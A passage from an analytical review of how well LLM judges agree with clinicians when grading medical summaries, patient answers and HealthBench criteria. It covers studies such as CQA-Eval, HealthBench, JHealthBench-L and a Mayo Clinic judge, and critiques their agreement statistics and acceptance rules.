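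To validate the jury, 20 clinicians graded 56 outputs on the same three qualities, with at least two clinicians per output. Thirty-one outputs were notes of medical visits and 25 were answers to health questions. The researchers put each grader's scores on a common scale, which removed differences in strictness.

| Agreement (ICC) | All 56 | Visit notes | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury and clinicians' average | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
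| Pairs of clinicians | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE and clinicians' average | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore and clinicians' average | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the LLM jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other, and that it can stand in for them. The overall lead is only 0.05, and the jury's 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury also had an easier comparison, because it was compared with the average grade from the clinicians who graded an output, while the clinicians were compared one to one. Some pairs of clinicians may have both graded as few as two of the same outputs, which is too few to measure their agreement.

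On visit notes, the task closest to summarising a record, the jury did worse than ROUGE and pairs of clinicians. On health questions, it did slightly worse than BERTScore, an automatic metric that compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference. These differences are all uncertain because there were so few outputs, but they give little reason to prefer the jury to an older metric when a good reference exists.

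The jury's 0.47 is much lower than o3-mini's 0.818, but part of the gap may come from the method. Bedi and colleagues combined the three qualities into one score per output before calculating agreement, so the jury's result couldn't benefit from some qualities usually scoring higher than others. The tasks, judges and graders also differed, so the two figures don't establish which judge is better.

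An ICC of 0.47 is too low to rely on the jury for deciding whether a particular visit note is acceptable. It is more useful for comparing models' average scores over many outputs, as MedHELM does. But averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one model, and all three jurors are among the nine models MedHELM ranks. The clinicians' grades cover only two of the 13 open-ended benchmarks, so the jury's accuracy on the other 11 is largely an assumption.

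### Counting errors in psychiatric histories

Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, had their judge list individual errors. A physician can use such a list to correct a summary, but can't tell from a score of 1 to 5 what needs correcting. Their system extracts events from the document a hospital writes when a patient leaves, dates them, and turns the timeline into a chronological summary. They tested it on 52 admissions of patients with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the events and wrote the summaries, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge.

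Annotators working with two psychiatric clinicians first checked all 15,891 events in the timelines. They found 608 timing errors and the judge found 602, but only about two-thirds of the errors were the same. In 175 cases, the annotators found that the system had given a date to a patient's existing medication or to a fact such as age, instead of marking it as coming before admission. The judge missed 169 of these. Such errors could lead a reader to think that the hospital had started a drug the patient was already taking.

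The judge listed 262 errors in the final summaries, and the annotators confirmed 39 of them. The two measures of agreement over the 52 summaries differed widely.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the error counts | 0.768 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC between the error counts | 0.105 |

The judge reported nearly seven times as many errors as the annotators upheld, but the summaries with the most reported errors also tended to have the most upheld ones. Much of the excess comes from one summary, in which the judge reported 100 errors and the annotators upheld five. Without that summary, the judge still reported almost five times as many errors as the annotators upheld.

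The rank correlation is probably too high. The annotators could only strike errors off the judge's list, so the count of upheld errors left out any the judge had missed. The judge reported no errors in 34 of the 52 summaries, so both counts were zero for those summaries whether or not they contained errors. In the timelines, where people checked every event, the judge missed almost all errors of one kind, so it could have missed some errors in the summaries too.

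Zhang and colleagues advise using the judge for sorting summaries for review, but not for reporting error rates. Reviewers at a hospital could start with the 18 summaries in which the judge reported errors, and they would dismiss about six false reports for every real one. To learn what the judge misses, they would also have to read a random sample of the 34 summaries it passed, without seeing its verdict.

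The researchers also suggest that the judge's ordering could be used to compare models. This use needs a separate test, because people checked the summaries of only one model. A judge may rank one model's summaries accurately and still grade another model's more strictly. Zhang and colleagues had already used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose among 11 models for the timelines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won with an average of 4.94 out of 5, against 4.93 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A slight preference for a model from the same developer could account for such a small lead. A separate measure, based on the medical concepts shared with the source, also put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, which gives the choice more support than the judge's scores alone.

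## Written answers to patients: grading whole answers or single sentences

A physician can grade an answer to a patient's question faster than a summary of a medical record, because the answer is only a paragraph or two long and there is no record to read first. Physicians' time is still expensive, so the design of the grading task matters. Krishna and colleagues found that people graded long summaries more consistently when they checked one clause at a time. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians also agree more when they grade medical answers sentence by sentence.

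### The experiment

Bologna and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from K-QA, a collection of real questions from users of a health app. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and another asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and could affect a baby. Each question came with an answer from physicians. The researchers added one from each of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, for a total of 300 answers.

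They hired six physicians through the freelance platform Upwork at $25 an hour. Three of them graded each answer on three qualities:

- Correctness: the answer agrees with current medical knowledge.
- Relevance: the answer addresses the patient's question.
- Communicating risks: the answer tells the patient about risks and about reasons to avoid a treatment.

For whole answers, the physicians gave one grade per quality on a five-step scale from "disagree" to "agree". For single sentences, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted and graded that sentence on the same scale. They graded up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, which covered most or all of a typical answer. Each physician graded the same 150 answers with both methods, alternating between them, so differences between the answers can't explain differences in agreement between the methods.

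The researchers then merged the five steps into three: agree, neutral and disagree. They also combined the sentence grades into a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect. It passed on relevance if at least one sentence was relevant, and on risk if at least one sentence mentioned a risk. The table gives the physicians' agreement as Randolph's kappa, a statistic related to Cohen's kappa.

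| Quality | Whole answers | Single sentences | Sentence grades combined into a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Grading by sentence raised agreement on correctness, more than halved it on relevance, and left it low on risks.

### Why physicians can check facts, but not omissions, one sentence at a time

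A physician can usually check a fact by reading only the sentence that states it. For example, the statement that Accutane isn't an antibiotic is true wherever it appears. Physicians are also less likely to skim past a mistake when they see one sentence at a time.

Relevance depends more on the rest of the answer. The physicians' answer about ringworm ends with a sentence on treatment. The patient asked only about the cause, so one grader could reasonably call that sentence irrelevant and another could call it useful context. Both might still find the whole answer relevant. The study's definition of relevance also includes addressing all of the patient's concerns, which one sentence rarely does. This may explain why agreement on the combined verdict was so low, even though almost every answer should contain at least one relevant sentence.

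Grading sentences one by one can't reveal an omission, and the same is true of grading the claims in book summaries. If an answer about Accutane left out the risk of birth defects, a physician could still mark every sentence correct. To notice the omission, the physician has to read the whole answer, recall the drug's risks and decide which ones the patient needs to know.

At the end of the study, the physicians graded six answers a second time. When grading whole answers, they repeated their own correctness grade 97% of the time but their own risk grade only 47% of the time, or about 17 times out of 36. Some of the disagreement between physicians on risks is therefore probably due to individual physicians lacking a settled standard, rather than to differences between their standards.

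After a possible omission is flagged, someone still has to judge whether it matters. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 sentences from hospital notes that a summary might have wrongly left out. They agreed on 72% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.43). When both rejected a sentence for the same reason, the reason was usually that the information wasn't important enough, rather than that the summary already covered it.

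Grading smaller units can also produce poor agreement in conversations. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' replies to people in crisis, reports a kappa of about 0.03 for whether individual turns were safe, compared with about 0.64 for criteria applied to the final turn of the same conversations.

### Randolph's kappa and lopsided grades

Randolph's kappa differs from Cohen's in how it estimates chance agreement. Cohen's uses the grades people actually gave, while Randolph's assumes that someone who guesses will choose every category equally often:

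κ = (p_o − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and k is the number of categories. Chance agreement is always 50% with two categories and 33% with three.

The two versions of kappa differ most when nearly all answers get the same grade. In the earlier invented example, the judge missed every bad answer but agreed with the expert 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa was −0.05, but Randolph's is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80.

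The correctness grades in CQA-Eval were about as lopsided. With sentence grading, each source of answers averaged between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. If each physician had marked 3% of sentences as incorrect at random, two physicians would still have agreed on 94% of sentences, and Randolph's kappa with three categories would have been 0.91, about the same as the 0.90 that the real physicians reached. The 0.90 therefore shows that the physicians agreed nearly all the sentences were correct, but not that they would pick out the same errors. Part of the rise from 0.74 may also come from more lopsided grades, since whole answers had lower average correctness scores.

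The number of categories also affects these figures. The two sentence-based figures for risks, 0.43 with three categories and 0.27 with two, correspond to almost the same raw agreement, 62% and 64%.

Randolph's kappa still has an advantage over Krippendorff's alpha, which can be misleadingly low when a fault is very rare. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which tested the medical model Med-PaLM 2, uses kappa for this reason. Agreement among three physicians exceeded 0.8 on 10 of the 12 questions about each answer. The other two questions were whether the answer missed important content and whether it included unnecessary content. These may be harder to judge, as CQA-Eval suggests, but Med-PaLM 2's answers also scored lowest on them, which left more room for disagreement.

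*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) reports both Randolph's kappa and alpha for the same ratings of medical answers. Kappa was generally modest and alpha generally poor. Readers can interpret either figure much better if a study also reports how often graders used each category.

### What the two methods cost

Grading a whole answer took an average of 239 seconds, and grading six sentences took 460. Three physicians grading 300 answers makes 900 gradings.

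| Method | Seconds per answer | Total hours | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 239 | 60 | $1,500 |
| Six sentences | 460 | 115 | $2,900 |
| Three sentences (estimate) | 230 | 57 | $1,400 |

At the $300 an hour that Croxford and colleagues assumed for physicians, the first two rows would be about $18,000 and $34,000.

The third row assumes that grading half as many sentences takes half as long. Bologna and colleagues found that scores from three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores from six, and concluded that grading three gives comparable results for half the work. For correctness and risks, the three-sentence scores also varied less than whole-answer grades.

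As with partial grading of summaries, the true saving is probably a little smaller, because the reading time stays the same. If reading takes one of the nearly eight minutes, grading three sentences would take about 260 seconds and cost about $1,600 in total. The correlation is high partly because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the grades of different sentences in an answer were unrelated, it would be about 0.71, the square root of 3/6.

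Grading three random sentences from each answer is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often a system makes factual errors across many answers. It is not reliable for checking whether a particular answer is safe, because if one of six sentences is wrong, a random three will miss it half the time.

The physicians rated sentence grading as more effort than grading whole answers (4.8 against 4.0 out of 7) but less frustrating (1.5 against 2.5). One found it tricky to keep the highlighted sentence in context, while another preferred sentence grading because it had more depth.

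### How the method changed the ranking

The grading method also affected which answers scored best. In each cell below, the first score comes from grading whole answers and the second from grading single sentences.

| Source of answers | Average length in tokens | Correctness | Relevance | Communicating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.31 |
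| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.31 |

The physicians' answers rose from last place to first on correctness when graders rated single sentences instead of whole answers. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers gave credit for length and elaboration. This is plausible because the same graders found almost nothing wrong with the individual sentences in the physicians' short answers. A judge validated against the whole-answer grades could reward length and still appear to agree with experts.

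The researchers also recommend sentence grading for ranking systems on risks, but the case for that is weaker. A longer answer has more room for warnings, so the gap between 0.03 and 0.38 may be partly real. Sentence grading could remove the gap simply because it can't penalise an answer for a missing warning.

### Why finer instructions helped the judge less

Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4o grade whole answers and, separately, single sentences, using nearly the same instructions as the physicians, and compared its grades with the physicians' average. On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians about as much as they agreed with each other, and sometimes more. Agreement on risks was lower under both methods.

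This is encouraging for relevance, where grading whole answers worked better than grading single sentences. It is much weaker evidence about correctness. The physicians considered nearly every sentence correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would also have scored very well. Comparing the judge with an average also favours it.

With the three-step grades, sentence-level instructions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks but lowered it on relevance. When the researchers combined the sentence grades into yes-or-no verdicts, agreement fell on all three qualities. The rule for combining them probably contributed. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of correct sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 17% of six-sentence answers that contain no errors.

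Physicians may also benefit more than language models from grading one sentence at a time. It made them spend almost twice as long on each answer. A language model doesn't get tired or bored partway through a paragraph, and highlighting a sentence doesn't give it medical knowledge it lacks.

In other studies, more detailed instructions have done little to help judges find omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians considered 34% of the answers incomplete in a way that could matter for safety. The table shows how well Llama 3.3 70B identified these incomplete answers with three increasingly detailed sets of instructions. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, with ties counting as half,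 so guessing gives 0.50.

| Instructions | F1 on incomplete answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step scale | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Five-step scale | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Checklist for each question | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The detailed instructions raised F1 by making the judge flag more answers, but they didn't make it any better at choosing which ones to flag. GPT-5 Mini, the strongest judge in the study, reached an AUC of only 0.56 on these answers.

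Judges and clinicians also sometimes marked the same answer incomplete for different reasons. In one case, a clinician wanted the answer to warn against weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge marked it incomplete for leaving out conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Their reasons fully matched in only about a quarter of the cases where both marked an answer incomplete.

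It seems more promising to split the task differently, by first listing the facts in the source and then checking whether the answer contains each one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted errors in notes of medical consultations and compared each flawed note with an intact copy. Across eight designs, judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when it contained added or altered facts, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Detection improved when a model checked the note against a list it had made of the facts in the consultation. But the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of intact notes.

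This method gives the judge something specific to look for, which grading the sentences already in the text does not. A model can make the list from the transcript of a consultation, but for a patient's question, someone with medical knowledge has to decide which warnings a good answer needs.

### What a narrower task gains and loses

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a more tightly defined task. The study covers a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians independently put each exchange into one of four categories and resolved disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the same categories.

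| Physicians' category | Exchanges | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Question within the assistant's scope, good answer | 884 | 832 (94%) |
| Question within its scope, bad answer | 324 | 294 (91%) |
| Question outside its scope, handled properly | 44 | 42 (95%) |
| Question outside its scope, handled improperly | 33 | 28 (85%) |

The LLM judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.852. This is stronger evidence than a high Randolph's kappa on nearly perfect answers, because the physicians found fault with 28% of the exchanges, and a judge that put everything in the largest category would have agreed with them only 69% of the time. The LLM judge flagged 322 of the 357 exchanges the physicians faulted, and 50 that they did not.

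Collaco and colleagues gave the judge much less discretion than a general request to grade quality would. The judge had to decide first whether the question was within scope, then whether the assistant had handled it properly. The prompt included the clinic's approved guidance, worked examples and rules for borderline cases. Two physicians had tried 132 invented questions on the assistant, and the researchers used disagreements about those to refine the prompt. They froze it before testing it on real patients.

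A narrow task doesn't guarantee close agreement. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark short exam answers as correct or incorrect. The physicians had a reference answer and could abstain, but their average pairwise Cohen's kappa was only 0.612. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for physicians against a consensus of their colleagues. These physicians worked without discussion or joint training, so shared rules for borderline cases may explain some of the higher agreement at the Mayo Clinic, along with the difference in tasks.

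The broad categories also group together errors that differ in how much they matter to patients. A "bad answer" could give dangerous advice, omit a detail, or fail to find any relevant information. The last is probably easy for a judge to recognise, so the judge may detect 91% of bad answers but a smaller share of the dangerous ones. The judge also rated the severity of safety concerns, but the agreement figures cover only the four categories.

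The categories also did not remove disagreement about what an answer should include. In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge found the answer incomplete or not specific enough, for example about timing or technique. Another ten were about generic advice to call emergency services. The physicians had accepted all of these answers, so the judge applied a stricter standard than they did within the same category.

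The assistant also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had access to additional clinical guidance, but the two could still share gaps in medical knowledge, which may explain some of the 35 faulty exchanges that the judge accepted. Testing a judge from another developer on the same exchanges would help show how many, and the physicians wouldn't have to grade anything again.

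## Health conversations graded criterion by criterion

Bologna and colleagues gave physicians a smaller task by dividing each answer into sentences. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead divides the grading standard into separate criteria. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria for grading a model's replies, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points. In one conversation about chest pain, for example, a reply earns nine points for telling the user to call the emergency number. An LLM judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the points add up to a score.

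OpenAI also released a set of physicians' decisions for testing the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes and reanalyses these labels. They consist of 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, and three to five graded the rest. Overall, the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time.

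The physician labels cover only 34 of the criteria, all broad enough to apply to many conversations. Thousands of others were each written for a single conversation. A judge that agrees with physicians on the 34 may still grade these too strictly or too leniently.

### How macro F1 works

Most studies that use these labels report macro F1. To calculate it, researchers first compute an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

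F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For "not met", a hit is a criterion that both the judge and the physician mark as not met. A false alarm is one that only the judge marks as not met, and a miss is one that only the physician marks as not met. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". In this invented example, the physician marks 77 of 100 criteria as met, the same share as in HealthBench.

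| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| Physician: not met | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

F1 is 132 / (132 + 10 + 11), or 0.86, for "met" and 26 / (26 + 11 + 10), or 0.55, for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.71. The two agree on 79% of the criteria. A judge that always answered "met" would agree on 77%, but its F1 for "not met" would be zero and its macro F1 only 0.44.

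GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on the real labels, close to the example judge's score. Many other patterns of errors could give the same score, but the example shows that a judge can reach 0.71 while missing 10 of the 23 failures.

### What physicians disagree about

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If each case had exactly two graders, this would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.36, because they would agree 65% of the time by chance. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% on criteria about expressing suitable uncertainty to 30.0% on criteria about asking the user for more information.

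Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in the labels into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the case | 81.8% |

The first row measures only general strictness. If a physician is strict about drug doses but lenient about tone, most of that effect appears in the last row, along with careless mistakes and replies that could reasonably pass or fail.

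The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, such as when both physicians pass one reply and both fail another, although Borgohain and Mariathas largely interpret it as disagreement. The published figures allow a rough split. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two graders disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance is 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. General strictness accounts for 2.4 of those 61 percentage points, which leaves roughly 59 of the 81.8 points as disagreement about particular cases. The remaining 23 or so are differences between replies that the physicians agree on.

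Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that could explain the disagreement, but most explained very little. The criterion accounted for 3.6–6.9% of it. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria that call for a value judgement, but the wording of the criterion and the length of the reply together explained about 1%. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly. A classifier that used simple features such as length distinguished split cases from unanimous ones 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and one that used the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

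Physicians also disagreed most about replies of medium quality, but this is partly a result of how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the share of physicians who passed a reply, so if nearly all physicians passed a reply, it counted as high quality and they necessarily disagreed little about it.

The most useful result concerns uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The uncertainty might come from missing context, as when a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning a kidney disease, or from unclear medical evidence about a condition the user has described in full.

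| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians would disagree by 2.55, from about 0.15 to 0.39. When the user leaves out something important, one physician may want the reply to ask about it while another accepts general advice. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear.

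This result doesn't prove that missing context causes the disagreement. Conversations with missing context may be graded on different criteria, including those about asking for more information, where physicians disagree most. The published comparison doesn't appear to adjust for this.

### More graders, better graders or clearer cases

Adding a third physician would help settle cases where the first two disagree. Other cases don't need a third vote, since two matching votes are already a majority of three. For HealthBench, the extra votes would add about 6,600 judgements, an increase of 11%. On a truly ambiguous case, however, a two-to-one vote might go the other way with three different physicians.

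Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas removed seven outliers' votes, and the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Training the physicians together might help more. When the researchers allowed each physician to interpret each criterion differently, those differences accounted for about half of the criterion's 15.8% share.

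The analysis can't show whether specialists would agree more. OpenAI's data doesn't identify the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign a specialty to each conversation and treated the one each physician graded most often as that physician's own. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases were in that specialty. They found no benefit from grading within one's own field, but the measure is so rough that they could easily have missed one.

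Writing clearer cases looks like the best way to reduce disagreement among physicians. Missing context and ambiguous wording explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but if physicians disagreed on conversations with these problems as rarely as on the others, the overall rate in the tagged set would fall by nearly a third, from 19% to 13%. This assumes that the problems cause the extra disagreement. When a conversation is meant to test whether the model asks for missing details, adding them would defeat its purpose, but the criterion could state which question the reply must ask.

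The analysis's main weakness is that each case had few graders. With only two physicians, a disagreement could be one physician's mistake or a lasting division in the profession. No physician graded the same case twice, so their consistency is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of borderline breast biopsies only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, better cases and criteria would remove less of the disagreement than the researchers hope.

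### How LLM judges compare with the physicians

GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 is within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other, which varied from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on the same labels. Gemma scored 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705), and the physicians scored 0.672. The study compared the judge with each physician's label, and each physician with the others who graded the same case, so neither side had the advantage of being scored against a majority vote.

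Disagreement among physicians only partly explains why GPT-4.1 scores no higher than 0.709, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it is the reason. When two physicians split, a judge has to contradict one of them. But if every case had two graders, a judge that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would still score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it decided the split cases. GPT-4.1 must therefore also contradict physicians who agree with each other. In the invented example, the judge is wrong on 21% of labels. Splits could account for only about 11 percentage points of that, so the judge would contradict both physicians on roughly one in eight of the cases where they agree.

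Judges with similar agreement can also err in opposite directions. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 of the labelled cases. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models did so more often. Either kind of judge would shift every score on the benchmark.

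Another comparison by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues shows the limits of testing on 34 broad criteria. They had two judges grade the same replies from gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published for that model with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Judge | Score on all of HealthBench | Score on the 34 shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 84.2 |
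| Qwen3 30B | 69.3 | 90.1 |

Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria but more lenient overall. Qwen3 nearly matched GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria but gave an overall score 16 points higher. OpenAI generated its own replies, which could explain part of the difference from GPT-4.1, but Gemma and Qwen3 graded identical text and their scores still differed by more than nine points. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore compare models only when the same judge has graded them. A developer needs physicians' labels on the specific criteria to know how lenient a judge is on them.

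### A Japanese version with its own labels

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) collected labels of that kind in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, with 1,022 criteria. Translation alone wasn't enough. For example, the chest pain conversation came from Brazil, and its translated criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies met that criterion, but 48 of them did after the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119.

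GPT-5.5 drafted the changes and a physician revised them. Two other physicians then checked the criteria for each consultation and graded one model's reply, with a budget of 15 minutes each for about 13 criteria. The whole project took about 80 physician-hours and cost 860,000 yen in physicians' pay, or roughly $5,700 at 150 yen to the dollar.

The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. A group that included physicians resolved the disagreements to form the reference labels. Nine judge configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against those labels, and the best was Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning mode off. Hisada and colleagues point out that all nine exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other.

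But the judges were scored against a better reference than the physicians were. Against the same settled labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than every judge. This comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because their own answers helped form the labels. When they agreed, their answer normally became the label, and when they disagreed, one of them still matched it. With 75.6% agreement, this alone gives them an average of 87.8%, which is also the average of their two scores.

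A rough estimate avoids both problems. If errors are independent, as in the model used earlier for panels, people who agree 75.6% of the time are each right about 86% of the time. The best judge's score of 0.851 is about the same, and the weakest judge's is several points lower. To test this directly, Hisada and colleagues would need another physician to grade the replies without contributing to the reference.

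They also checked English-language judges on 52 of the original conversations that have public HealthBench labels. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728. This subset has only 852 physician labels, so it is weak evidence against the result of the larger test, in which Gemma scored slightly above the physicians. But it shows that the ranking of judges and physicians can change with the sample.

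| Labels | Judges' macro F1 | Physicians' macro F1 | Judges' reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HealthBench labels, Gemma 4 31B | 0.698 | 0.672 | Individual physicians |
| HealthBench labels on 52 conversations | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 | Individual physicians |
| Japanese version | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 | Settled labels |

The Japanese judges' higher scores don't show that they are more accurate. Their reference was easier to match, and the Japanese criteria are mostly specific to one consultation. The share of criteria met also affects macro F1. Physicians agreed about as often in Japan as on HealthBench (75.6% against roughly 78%), but their macro F1 was 0.756 in Japan and 0.672 on HealthBench. The Japanese labels were split almost evenly, with 48% of criteria met, whereas 77% were met on HealthBench, so each disagreement there lowers the F1 for "not met" more.

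Even when a judge and a physician agree perfectly on whether a reply meets the criteria, the score can be wrong because the criteria are wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from HealthBench itself. One set of criteria gave seven points for suggesting that a breastfeeding mother split or skip doses of her antidepressant, and deducted ten for suggesting such changes without consulting her psychiatrist. Another deducted eight points for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions.

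### When matching another physician is good enough

Researchers often accept a judge if it agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, turned this into an explicit rule. Their judge is acceptable if it meets either of two conditions:

- Its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the individual physicians' scores.
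- The 95% interval around its macro F1 includes the physicians' average.

One study tested gpt-oss-120b as a judge of replies about patients' laboratory reports. Three senior physicians graded one model's replies to 159 reports on a total of 1,296 criteria. The judge scored 0.930 against the physicians' majority, with an interval of 0.915 to 0.945. Each physician was also compared with the other two, with a fourth breaking ties, and they scored 0.913, 0.918 and 0.883, an average of 0.904. The judge and the physicians were both measured against what amounts to a majority of three people, so this comparison is fairer than most.

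The physicians in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed far more than HealthBench's did, probably because the criteria were narrower. Other physicians had broken each expected answer into the smallest parts that a person could grade separately, such as one calculation. Agreement was highest on calculations (0.962) and much lower on applying evidence to the patient (0.801). HealthBench's criteria explain little of the disagreement among its physicians, but all 34 are broad, so comparing them can't show what much narrower criteria would achieve.

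The judge passed easily, but the rule is lenient. Its second condition is easier to meet in a small study, because fewer labels give a wider interval. A judge that scored 0.86 would fail with 159 reports but probably pass with 16, because the interval would be about three times as wide and likely to reach the physicians' average.

An overall score can also hide weakness on the criteria that matter most. On critical errors, such as changing a patient's reported values, the judge scored 0.906 and the physicians averaged 0.930. We can infer from the published figures that the judge found 14 of the 17 critical errors that the majority saw and raised three false alarms. With only 17 errors to find, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 57%. The judge would still pass the rule on critical errors alone, because the interval for its score, 0.825 to 0.970, includes the physicians' average.

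Even a lenient rule is better than none. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, compared GPT-4.1 with two physicians on 292 criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.89 with each other, yet they concluded that the judge was an effective substitute for human judgement. It would almost certainly have failed both of Zhao and colleagues' conditions. GPT-4.1 scored higher here than on HealthBench, where it was about level with physicians, so a judge's score means little without the human score for comparison.

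*BenGER*, the German legal benchmark, uses a stricter method, the alternative annotator test. It removes one reviewer at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining reviewers at least as well as the removed reviewer did, within a set allowance. To pass, the judge must succeed for at least half of the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell one short, succeeding for two of five, although *BenGER* also found that judge grades were within the range of human disagreement. In a related test against a single expert's grades, GPT-5.4 mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models.

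Matching another physician is a reasonable standard when the judge replaces a single physician and developers will average its grades over many replies. The standard is weaker when physicians often disagree, because a judge can then meet it and still make many mistakes. It also doesn't account for the fact that averaging partly cancels out the habits of HealthBench's 186 physicians but not those of a single judge.

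A better rule would set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and require the 95% interval for the difference between judge and physicians to exclude any larger shortfall. A small sample would then make passing harder, not easier. Hisada and colleagues used this approach to compare judges with each other, allowing a shortfall of 0.03. Zhao and colleagues' judge would probably meet that limit overall, since even the lower end of its interval is above the physicians' average. It would almost certainly fail on critical errors, where its score is 0.024 below the physicians' and the interval is wide.

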